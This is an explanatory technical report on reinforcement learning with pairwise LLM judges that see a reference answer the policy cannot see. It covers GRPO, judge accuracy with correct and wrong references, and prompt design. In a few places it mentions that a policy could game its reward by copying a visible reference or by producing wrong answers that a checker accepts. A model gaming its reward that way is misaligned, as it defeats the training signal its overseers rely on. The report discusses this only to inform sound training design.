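# Reinforcement Learning from Pairwise Verdicts by an LLM Judge That Sees a Reference Answer

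## Why give the judge an answer the model cannot see

Reinforcement learning from pairwise verdicts trains a large language model on tasks where no program can grade its answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt. A second language model, the judge, reads them two at a time and picks the better of each pair, and training then makes answers like the winners more likely. In one version, the judge also reads a reference answer that the model being trained never sees. A person or a stronger model wrote this answer beforehand, and it is assumed to be good.

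Neither having the model copy a reference answer nor having a program compare the two answers is enough, though both look more direct than using a judge. The reasons depend on where reinforcement learning gets its signal and when that signal is unavailable.

### One prompt, eight answers

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains the process with a single maths problem and eight attempts at it. The model in training, called the policy, samples each attempt, so the eight differ. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the eight form a group. A checker gives a rollout 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make right rollouts more probable and wrong ones less probable. The policy learns from groups that contain both, because a group with only wrong rollouts has no success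 to imitate and a group with only right ones has no failure to move away from.

The workhorse rule for turning marks into adjustments is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it trained an extra network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforced whatever beat the prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The number that decides how hard the optimiser pushes a rollout up or down is its advantage:

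advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing boosts rare events, raising the score of a lone success among eight from +0.88 to +2.65. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that it also gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never solves, which they call a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide. Bay and Yearick calculated that when marks are simply right or wrong, the total push from one prompt is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. Other things equal,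 a group with one success in eight pushes about 66 per cent as hard as an evenly split group under GRPO, and about 44 per cent as hard under Dr. GRPO. A group whose answers all get the same mark exerts no push under either rule.

### Where marking by program runs out

A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running tests on code. Verifiable rewards are attractive because they are hard to fool. The older practice was to train a reward model on human preferences. A reward model is a network that outputs one score per answer, and policies learned to exploit its mistakes.

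Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no final answer that a program can match against a key. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by this problem. Other tasks have a correct answer that can be written in many ways. For example, two formulas can describe the same piecewise function and share almost no symbols. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues collected 168 such answers on which math-verify, a popular rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. People settled each case and sided with o3 in 94 per cent of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it makes math-verify look less reliable than it is overall, but the training runs also favoured a language-model checker. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, averaged 13.3 on a set of maths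 and science benchmarks before training. Training on problems of this kind raised its average to 16.3 when math-verify marked the answers and to 31.8 when a strong language model checked equivalence.

Verifiable rewards also fail on tasks that have a good answer key if the tasks are too hard for the model. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a maths training set. The model produced at least one correct rollout on fewer than half the problems. On the others, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing. *Off-Context GRPO* (July 2026) calls this the "learning cliff", and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (July 2026) calls it the "dead zone".

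Even a policy that sometimes solves a problem can often fail every attempt in a group. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. Increasing the group to 32 lowers that to 19 per cent but requires four times as much sampling. Using recorded solve rates for about 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44 per cent of groups of eight are either all wrong or all right. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 prompts through training and found that many went a long stretch without one correct sample, and that there were more such prompts when the policy was weak.

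It is less clear how much this hurts the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of all-wrong problems and the model's relative performance. But a better model also fails every attempt on fewer problems, so the correlation doesn't establish which causes which. *POPE* provides stronger evidence, because Qu and colleagues tested the obvious remedies. They rewarded the policy for more varied word choices, loosened the limits on how far a rare success could move it, and mixed in easier problems. None of these made many more of the hard problems solvable, and adding easier problems mostly shifted the training towards those problems.

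Giving every wrong solution a 0 also discards information, because eight wrong solutions are rarely wrong to the same degree. One may set up the right equation and make a mistake in the last line, while another misreads the question. A judge that could tell them apart would give the policy a signal to learn from.

### The judge

An LLM judge is a language model that reads answers and returns a verdict that training uses as reward. In pointwise judging, it looks at one answer on its own and scores it, say from 1 to 10, or marks it right or wrong. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

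Pairwise judging can give a training signal even when every rollout in a group is wrong. As long as some rollouts win more of their comparisons than others, their rewards differ and the advantages are not all zero. This can do harm when the answers are equally bad. A checker would give eight such answers a reward of zero each, which is harmless, but a pairwise judge still has to pick winners, and GRPO trains on the ranking even though it reflects no difference in quality.

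Verdicts can also be used in a simpler procedure, direct preference optimization (DPO). It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts the policy's probabilities towards the chosen one. It needs no separate reward model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes DPO as turning alignment into a classification problem on preference data. Shi and colleagues train with DPO and use their judge's verdicts to label the chosen answer in each pair.

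Without a reference answer, the judge has to be able to identify a good answer itself. On a question the policy gets wrong in all eight attempts, the judge may also be unable to do this, and its verdict will then depend on something other than quality. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, for instance, or answers in a particular position in the prompt.

The reference answer is meant to help the judge, because comparing an answer with a known good one can be easier than judging it unaided. The clearest example is *Gained In Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to reason in languages such as Swahili while the judge read an English solution. The judge only has to pick which of two Swahili attempts is closer in meaning to the English text, instead of assessing mathematical reasoning in a language it handles poorly. The paper describes this comparison as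 an easier, translation-style task.

However, a reference makes judging easier only if good answers visibly resemble it. Two translations of the same argument will, but two proofs of the same theorem by different routes may share little beyond the last line, and two good poems on the same subject may share nothing. In those cases, the reference could even mislead the judge by making a sound but unfamiliar answer look wrong.

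### Information for the teacher only

The reference answer is an example of privileged information, which is available during training but not when the trained system is used. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed using such information to bring a teacher into machine learning. In the standard setup, a learner receives examples and labels. They added what a human teacher supplies along with the label, such as explanations, comments and comparisons.

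*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) replaces the training pairs (x, y) with triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information. In one of its examples, a program must classify biopsy images as cancer or not. Each image from a past patient also has a pathologist's written report. Surgeons who need an answer during an operation cannot wait for a report, so the finished program must work from the image alone, but the reports can still be used to train it.

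In theory, under ideal conditions, a teacher's extra information can greatly reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. With n examples, the error bound shrinks as 1/√n when no available rule fits the data perfectly, and as 1/n when one does. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that the slower rate needs 100,000 examples to reach a bound of the same order as the faster rate reaches with 320. An ideal teacher, who could tell the learner exactly how far each example departs from the best possible rule, would bring the faster rate to the harder case as well. Real teachers don't know those quantities, so the information they give has to predict, by a fairly simple rule, which examples the best rule fits poorly. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions under which the speed-up holds, and *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged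 ERM* (2023) likewise ties the original result to low-dimensional privileged information.

Robotics researchers have applied this idea, and Sutawika and colleagues call it the key ingredient in several recent successes in the field. A simulator can provide the exact position of every object and the friction of the floor. A controller given this information learns its task quickly. A second controller, which has only a real robot's cameras and sensors, then learns to imitate the first.

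Training a language model with a privileged judge uses the same asymmetry but little of the mathematics. In the 2009 scheme the learning algorithm itself processes the extra information, whereas here only the judge does, and the policy receives only rewards. Sutawika and colleagues argue briefly that the benefit carries over, because a judge with a reference gives more accurate feedback without needing training, so the policy should need less data. That is plausible, but it needs testing in each setting, because the classical bounds are for classifiers learning from labelled examples.

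The reference is hidden from the policy because a policy that could read it while writing would earn reward by copying, and because users will not supply an answer with their question. An alternative is to train the policy to imitate the references directly, which both Sutawika's and Shi's groups do as a first stage. But Qu and colleagues found that imitating expert solutions often limited what later reinforcement learning could gain, even though the same solutions were useful as guidance. With a judge, the policy learns from its own attempts, and the reference only influences which of them it repeats.

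### Three arrangements that look alike

Papers use "reference-based" judging to describe different procedures, and the differences determine whether the method can help with the all-wrong group. Many papers also use "reference policy" to mean the model before training, which is unrelated to reference answers.

In privileged pairwise judging, the judge reads two rollouts and the reference, then says which rollout is better. The reference informs every verdict but is not one of the candidates, so a rollout can win even when all the rollouts are wrong. Sutawika and colleagues turn these verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning, and Shi and colleagues turn them into pairs for DPO. The rest of this report focuses mainly on this method of judging.

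The reference can instead be the opponent, with the judge picking the better of one rollout and the reference. The judge need not be told that either text is trustworthy, so it may have no answer it can rely on. The reward then measures whether the policy has caught up with whoever wrote the reference, which it has not early in training. All eight rollouts lose and score 0, and the signal disappears as it did with the checker. Aggarwal and colleagues use a related scheme in which one rollout, picked at random, is the opponent for the rest of its group. These matches are closer because the policy wrote both texts.

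The judge can instead score each rollout on its own against the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues call a judge in this role a generative verifier. It needs only one verdict per rollout, and it handles formulas that can be written correctly in many ways. But if the verdict is only right or wrong, all eight rollouts in a group of failures again score zero. A finer scale would separate them, provided the judge applied it consistently across rollouts.

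### A better judge and a better model

A more accurate judge does not necessarily produce a better trained model. One of the checkers Aggarwal and colleagues tried, a small language model fine-tuned for the purpose, agreed with the human labels on 83 per cent of their 168 disputed answers, while math-verify agreed on 6 per cent. Yet Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.5 after training on that checker's marks, compared with 16.3 after training with math-verify and 13.3 before any training. They take this as a sign that even slight imperfections in a verifier can do serious damage during training. The kind of error may also matter, since a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts but gains little when the checker rejects correct ones.

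The case for giving the judge a reference answer depends on whether it improves the judge and, separately, whether it improves the model trained with that judge. Sutawika and colleagues measured both and found a much larger gain for the judge. Access to the reference raised the judge's accuracy at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones from 76.4 to 85.8 per cent. The model trained with that judge averaged 64.6 per cent across four tests, against 63.5 per cent for a model trained with the same judge without the reference.

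## Choosing the reference answers

Sutawika and colleagues measured their gain in judge accuracy on problems where a solution is either correct or incorrect. On other tasks a reference may help less, or make the judge worse. So a practitioner has to decide whether the task suits references before writing any.

### One acceptable answer or many

When choosing reference answers, the main difference between tasks is how many answers would be acceptable. A question about the year a treaty took effect has one right answer, whereas a news article has many good summaries that include different facts.

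In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, tested a judge on both kinds of task. They studied pointwise error detection rather than pairwise choice. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read one answer at a time and reported any errors, and they varied what else it saw alongside the answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

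| Shown beside the answer | Single-answer questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the single-answer questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source text that contained the evidence. Kumar and colleagues point out that part of this advantage is mechanical. A correct answer repeats the reference, so it is easy for the judge to recognise, and the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4 per cent of correct answers. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the gap there was smaller, with 88.2 per cent caught using the reference and 85.0 per cent using the source. This run was exploratory, but two repeats gave almost the same figures.

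Mechanical matching is useful in training, since the judge is supposed to compare responses with the reference. But a program can often do this too, and if the answer is a number or a name, a verifiable reward may work with less compute. A judge with a reference is most useful when the content of a good answer is fixed but can be expressed in different ways, as with a translated argument or a formula.

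The results were different for the news summaries. Without the article or a reference summary, the judge flagged 93 per cent of the sentences that human annotators had marked as wrong, but also 80 per cent of the correct ones. Showing it the article cut the second figure to 31 per cent, while showing it a human-written reference summary instead raised it to 85 per cent. Kumar and colleagues think the judge was treating anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article supported it.

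Showing the judge the reference alongside the article also removed 82 per cent of the precision that the article had added. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, was 0.544 with neither text, 0.739 with the article alone and 0.579 with both. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge compared the two short summaries because this was easier than searching the article for evidence, but they did not test this.

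It is hard to know how far the result carries over to pairwise judging, because it comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. A pairwise judge can also misjudge some sentences and still pick the better summary, if its errors hurt both summaries equally. But the false alarms would probably fall more on whichever summary covered different facts from the reference, and a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to predict what the reference writer found interesting.

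The pairwise evidence is more encouraging. Shi and colleagues had 11 open-source judges compare answers with and without a reference, and the reference raised the average agreement between any two judges from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent. The gain was 7.1 points on MTBench, a set of open-ended questions, but only 2.7 points on InstruSum, a summarisation set. But agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because judges that rely on the same reference will agree more even when it leads them to the wrong verdict.

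If a task has many good answers, the judge can use several references. Shi and colleagues tried this with references from different frontier models and took a majority vote over the verdicts. Average accuracy rose only from 81.4 per cent with one reference to 82.2 with three and 82.3 with five, though using five references took five times as many judge calls.

When a prompt comes with a source document, showing the judge the source seems a better use of effort. The judge doesn't need the whole document. In a separate test on answers written from retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11 per cent of the text. It found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms.

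### Can a correct reference hurt on a single-answer task?

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without a reference on plans made by AI agents, which carry out a request by calling software tools in a suitable order. Six judges marked the plans on four aspects, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and a program marked the same aspects against a verified plan. When the judges were given the verified plan as a reference, some of them, including the open model QwQ-32B, tracked the program's marks more closely. GPT-5.4 moved further from the program's marks by 1.5 percentage points, and Gemini-2.5-Pro by 3.9.

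Verma and colleagues attribute this to over-anchoring, meaning that the judge leans on the reference instead of assessing the plan. To check, they gave two judges a reference from an unrelated task. On the hard version of the requests, with plans written by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini's agreement with the program was 84.6 per cent without a reference, 78.9 with the correct one and 78.9 with the unrelated one. QwQ-32B stayed between 84.4 and 84.6 throughout. (The paper's main results put Gemini at 82.2 with the correct reference on hard requests, so the size of its drop is uncertain.)

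This control seems to show something other than anchoring, because the presence of a reference changed how Gemini marked the plans, while the content of the reference made little difference. If Gemini had really measured the plans against an unrelated reference, it would have found the wrong tools in nearly all of them, and its agreement with the program would have collapsed, which did not happen.

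The comparison also makes the judges without a reference look better than they are. Their prompt told them to start from full marks, and most of the plans were good. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have agreed with the program about 96.1 per cent of the time on easy requests, 92.5 on medium ones and 84.5 on hard ones. Without a reference, Gemini scored 95.7, 92.2 and 84.6. So the reference made Gemini worse than a baseline that involved hardly any judging. That baseline would be useless in training because it gives every rollout the same mark.

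The proposed mechanism is also unsettled. Verma and colleagues say that frontier judges penalise plans whose steps come in a different but equivalent order. But the program penalises those plans too, so this should have brought the judges' scores closer to the program's. Their case studies of Gemini instead show it being too lenient. In one, a user asked for a bacterial growth rate, a safe storage temperature and a shelf life. The plan never calculated the shelf life, yet Gemini gave its sequence full marks with the reference and half marks without it.

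### Who writes the reference

Reference answers traditionally come from people, who take a long time to write them. The answers also go out of date. For example, a correct answer about who holds an office can become wrong within a year. Shi and colleagues use a stronger model instead because it costs less and can cover every prompt in a training set. A translation is a special case, in which a good answer already exists in a language the judge reads well. Having the judge write its own references is the cheapest option.

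Judges without a reference agree less with experts and give credit to wrong answers, according to Ma and colleagues, who cite *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) and a 2026 paper by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala. This is a reason to find some reference rather than use none.

A judge's own answer is a doubtful substitute, because it gives the judge no new information. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judge models that each answered a question first and then used that answer as the reference when marking other models' answers. On MMLU Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets, and they tested only pointwise judging.

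They warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one because it doesn't match. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, they found that the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly rose from 0.28 to 0.57 when the model used its own answer as the reference, after controlling for whether the answer under review was right. This makes it easier to choose a judge, because an ordinary exam score then predicts how well the model judges, but it is a problem for training on hard questions, where the judge's own answers are least reliable. If the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, the policy could even be rewarded for them.

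A judge may generate its own answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a question and an answer but no evidence, it wrongly flagged 54 per cent of correct answers, compared with 20 per cent when they left out the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and use it as a reference, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

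The same model can still write useful references if it is given more information than the judge. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check a single value in a software call, such as the ID of a rental car. To keep the input short, they showed the judges only the first 1,000 characters of each earlier search result. In one case the correct ID appeared near character 3,000, and all four judges rejected it. The researchers then had a separate model read the full history and write down the value it expected and where that value came from. With this reference, all four judges accepted the ID.

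Ma and colleagues measured the chance that a judge scores a correct value above a wrong one; guessing would give 50 per cent. On ComplexFuncBench, a set of tasks with several steps, Qwen3.8-27B reached 78.9 per cent as a judge without a reference and 81.8 per cent when it wrote its own reference from the shortened input. It reached 95.1 per cent when a second copy of the same model wrote the reference with the full history and time to reason. Removing the full history lowered the figure to 85.5 per cent, and removing the reasoning lowered it to 88.2. With a reference written by the smaller Qwen3-8B, the judge reached 88.6 per cent, still well above its result without a reference.

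Ma and colleagues also let the reference writer see the value under review, and it then named a wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often. For training, this suggests writing the references before sampling any rollouts, or at least not showing the rollouts to whoever writes the references.

### What judges do with a wrong reference

Any large set of reference answers will contain mistakes. Two papers from 2026 appear to conflict on how judges handle them. Ma and colleagues found that judges follow a wrong reference, while Lee, Hwang and colleagues, in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges often override it.

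Ma and colleagues replaced the correct values in references with wrong ones, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On the two of their three benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the four judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. The chance of ranking a correct value above a wrong one fell from at least 92 per cent for every judge to between 43 and 78 per cent. The edit also overturned verdicts that the judges had got right without a reference. None of the four was a general-purpose frontier model.

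Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on factual questions from four datasets. Each question had its original reference and a false one, plus a sentence-long answer to match each. They told the judges to mark an answer correct if it agreed with the reference provided, whatever that reference was. Some false references were random answers of the same type, which could be absurd. One replaced Shere Khan, the tiger who hunts Mowgli in *The Jungle Book*, with the actor Bing Russell. Others were plausible errors, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes.

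The table gives the share of answers matching a false reference that each judge accepted, on the science questions of the SciQ dataset.

| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Most of the disagreement between the papers disappears once the references are separated by plausibility. Judges resisted absurd references and mostly followed plausible ones. The third benchmark of Ma and colleagues fits this pattern. Its wrong values came from a mechanical rule, and the judges rarely accepted them when they had no reference. After the swap, the acceptance rate rose by at most 20 points.

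What the judge learned in training also affects how often it overrules the reference. Lee and colleagues found that judges overruled a false reference more often when it named a famous person than an obscure one, and more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. A rental car's ID is at the other extreme, because nothing a model learned in training can contradict it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are no better at sticking to the reference. That holds among the open models they compared, but GPT-5, the strongest judge in the study, lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any dataset when the reference was false. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5, so a strong judge chosen today will probably follow the reference even when it is wrong. Outdated references are a particular danger because they are plausible, having once been true, and because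 they concern changing facts, on which judges defer to the reference most readily.

An older or weaker judge is more likely to make the opposite error on well-known facts and overrule the reference. Lee and colleagues count this as an error because they define a correct answer as one that matches the reference. In training it could be useful, since it would stop some bad references from corrupting the reward. But a judge that rejects a false reference may not accept the true answer either. With random false references on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted the true answer only 14.5 per cent of the time, so it usually rejected both answers. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer 77 per cent of the time. In a pairwise comparison, a judge like Qwen-2.5-72B might still prefer the true answer, while GPT-4o would have little basis for choosing. Telling the judge to rely only on the reference reduced the overruling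 but did not end it.

The remaining case, in which the reference is right and the judge would have answered wrongly, matters most for training. Lee and colleagues did not study it directly, but one of their comparisons bears on it. For questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, they made the judge's answer the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, which suggests judges can accept a true reference they would not have produced themselves. However, some of the differences between the answers may have been slight. In one example, the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

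### An audit before training

A small test can show how a particular judge will behave on a particular task, which these results cannot. It needs a few hundred pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy, with a trusted label showing which answer in each pair is better. The labels can come from an answer key if one exists; otherwise, people have to supply them. The judge then compares every pair under three conditions: with the true reference, with a wrong one, and with none. Each pair should appear in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position does not distort the result.

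The wrong references should resemble the mistakes that the real set is likely to contain. One good choice is a wrong answer from the model that wrote the references. Another is a wrong answer that agrees with the worse answer of the pair, because a wrong reference does the most harm in that case. References from unrelated prompts test only whether the judge reads the reference at all.

| Pattern of accuracies | Likely meaning | What to do |
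|---|---|---|
| True well above none, wrong well below none | The judge follows the reference | Use it if errors are rare enough |
| True well above none, wrong close to none | The judge uses good references and disregards bad ones | Use it |
| All three about equal | The judge ignores the reference | Change the prompt or the judge, or save the expense |
| True and wrong about equal, none different | The judge reacts to the presence of a reference, not its content | Change the prompt or the judge |
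| True below none, wrong lower still | Even correct references mislead the judge | Show the source instead, or judge without a reference |

In the first pattern, the three accuracies also give a limit on how many errors the reference set can contain. If a share e of the references is wrong, the judge's average accuracy will be (1 − e) × true + e × wrong. The references improve on having none as long as

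e < (true − none) / (true − wrong)

Sutawika and colleagues' judge was 85.8 per cent accurate with a reference and 76.4 per cent accurate without one. If it scored 40 per cent with a wrong reference, the limit would be 9.4 / 45.8, or about 21 per cent. To estimate e, someone has to check a sample of the references by hand. Finding 5 errors in 100 would put the true rate between about 2 and 11 per cent, well below the limit in this example.

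Going near the limit would be unwise for two reasons. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across prompts, but references are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, where a good judge matters most. A wrong reference also biases every comparison in a group in the same direction, so the resulting errors don't cancel out over a rollout's several comparisons, as some of the judge's ordinary mistakes do.

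Small differences between the conditions may be noise. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin of error on a single figure is about 4 points either way. A more sensitive test, which Kumar and colleagues use, looks only at the pairs on which the verdict changed. If adding the reference corrected 28 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong, accuracy would rise by 4 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

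On tasks with many good answers, the pairs judged with a true reference also need to be split by whether the better answer resembles the reference or takes a different approach. If most good answers in the sample happen to resemble the reference, a judge can score well overall while failing on nearly all of those that don't. Training with that judge would steer the policy away from good answers that the reference writer did not think of.

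## Telling the judge how to use the reference

If an audit shows that the judge ignores or misuses the reference, the prompt is the easiest thing to change. A reference can serve as a source of facts for checking answers, an example of good work, or a target for answers to resemble. Each use favours different rollouts, so the prompt has to specify how the judge should use the reference.

Earlier prompts largely let the judge decide how to use the reference. The reference-guided prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) told the judge to begin by comparing both answers with the reference. *RevisEval* (2024) did the same and listed qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, but its prompt didn't specify how much a difference from the reference should count.

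### Judging with the reference or matching to it

Shi and colleagues wrote two more explicit prompts. RefEval asks which answer follows the user's instruction better, and presents the reference as an effective and factually correct example. It gives the judge six things to consider:

1. Each answer should do everything the instruction asks and contain nothing unrelated.
2. Its facts, especially numbers, should be right, and the judge should check them against the reference.
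3. It should be brief unless the instruction calls for an explanation.
4. The judge should work out what makes the reference successful, then see how closely each answer matches that.
5. Content that goes beyond the reference counts against an answer.
6. The order of the two answers should make no difference.

RefMatch instead tells the judge to pick the answer that is more similar to the reference in substance rather than wording. The judge first identifies which aspects of the reference are essential for the instruction, and it gives no credit for shared words or formatting if an answer fails to do what the user asked. As with RefEval, the judge marks down extra content. Under both prompts, it replies with only the label of the winner.

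As a control, Shi and colleagues also wrote a prompt with RefEval's criteria but no reference.

### How much the wording matters

They tested these prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the references, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often the judges agreed with these human choices, averaged over judges and datasets. LLMBar and HREF are earlier benchmarks that supply both test pairs and judge prompts.

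| Prompt | Without reference | With reference | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% | 1.7 |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.3 |
| RefMatch | 73.7% | 77.7% | 4.0 |
| RefEval | 73.7% | 79.1% | 5.4 |

Shi and colleagues report that RefEval beats the LLMBar prompt, which has no reference, by 6.8 points. But 1.4 of those points come from better wording alone, because their control prompt also beat the LLMBar prompt. The effect of the reference is better measured by RefEval's 5.4-point lead over the control. Even that may be high, since the paper's results for individual judges show an average gain of only 4.2 points.

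The LLMBar result is the clearest sign that a reference does little by itself. The LLMBar prompt puts the reference at the end, under a heading that attributes it to a strong AI assistant, and does not explain how to use it. With this prompt, judges scored 73.3 per cent using references they had written themselves and only 0.7 points higher, 74.0 per cent, using references from GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

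HREF's small gain is harder to explain this way, because its judge is told to compare each answer with the reference for faithfulness to the instruction, natural language and accuracy. But the judge also has to say which answer it prefers on aesthetic grounds, and this may undo some of the benefit.

More than half of RefEval's lead over the HREF reference prompt comes from one dataset, LLMBar-Adversarial. In each of its pairs, the worse answer strays from the instruction but has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or tidy formatting. RefEval scored 74.9 per cent there and the HREF prompt 62.3. On MTBench, a set of more ordinary chat questions, RefEval scored 76.7 and the HREF prompt scored 76.5 both with and without a reference. MTBench left little room for improvement, since human experts agree with each other on only 81 per cent of its pairs.

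The control prompt scored only 70.9 per cent on MTBench, compared with 74.6 for LLMBar's plain prompt, possibly because a preference for brief answers suits chat questions poorly. Some of RefEval's gain over the control may therefore come from undoing harm caused by the wording. The best of the five reference-free prompts on each dataset gives an average of 76.1 per cent, 3 points below RefEval. Picking the best prompt after seeing the results favours the reference-free side, so the reference probably raised these judges' scores by 3 to 5 points.

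On LLMBar-Adversarial, references raised the judges' accuracy by 7.1 points but the agreement between them by only 2.0, the smallest gain in agreement on any of the datasets. Without a reference, the judges agreed 76 per cent of the time but were right only 68 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed only about 56 per cent of the time, so they often picked the same attractive but wrong answer.

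### Instructions or position?

The position of the reference in the prompt could also explain some of RefEval's success. The reference comes before the two answers in RefEval and RefMatch, but after them in the LLMBar and HREF prompts. Shi and colleagues also tried RefEval-Rules, in which they told the judge to use the reference to understand what a successful answer looks like, but put the reference last. It scored only 75.2 per cent. A variant of RefMatch with the reference last, in which the judge was also asked to reason before giving its verdict, scored 76.2.

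The four prompts with the reference last scored between 74.0 and 76.2 per cent, and the two with it first scored 77.7 and 79.1. This may be because the models process text from left to right, so a judge that sees the reference last has already processed both answers by then. If it replies with only a label, it can't go back over them. But the prompts also differ in other ways, and no experiment moved the reference while keeping the wording fixed, though a practitioner could run that test in an afternoon.

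### Which judges gain

The next table lists the judges in order of their accuracy with the control prompt. The last column is the difference between RefEval and the control.

| Judge | LLMBar prompt, no reference | Control | RefEval | Gain from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
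| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |

The control matters because better wording can raise accuracy even without a reference. For Llama-3-8B, better wording accounts for 12.2 of the 17.4 points gained from the LLMBar prompt to RefEval. According to the paper's appendix, RefEval significantly improved on the reference-free baselines for every model, but the paper's figures contradict this for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy barely changed, and for Qwen2.5-14B, which was slightly less accurate with RefEval than with the control.

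The gains seem to depend more on a judge's accuracy without a reference than on its size, although Shi and colleagues describe them as larger for smaller models. The four judges that scored below 73 per cent with the control gained 7.7 points on average, and the three above 83 per cent gained 0.2. Mistral-Nemo gained the most despite being larger than most of the others. With a reference, Gemma-2-9B came within 0.2 points of Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost eight times its size. Using the smaller judge could save a lot of money in training, where a judge compares many pairs for every prompt.

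How much a judge gains also depends on which model wrote the reference. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 points from GPT-4o's references but only 0.2 from those of Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.5 points from GPT-4o's references and 2.1 from Tulu's. A weak judge seems to benefit from almost any worked example, but a stronger one only from a reference containing something it would have missed.

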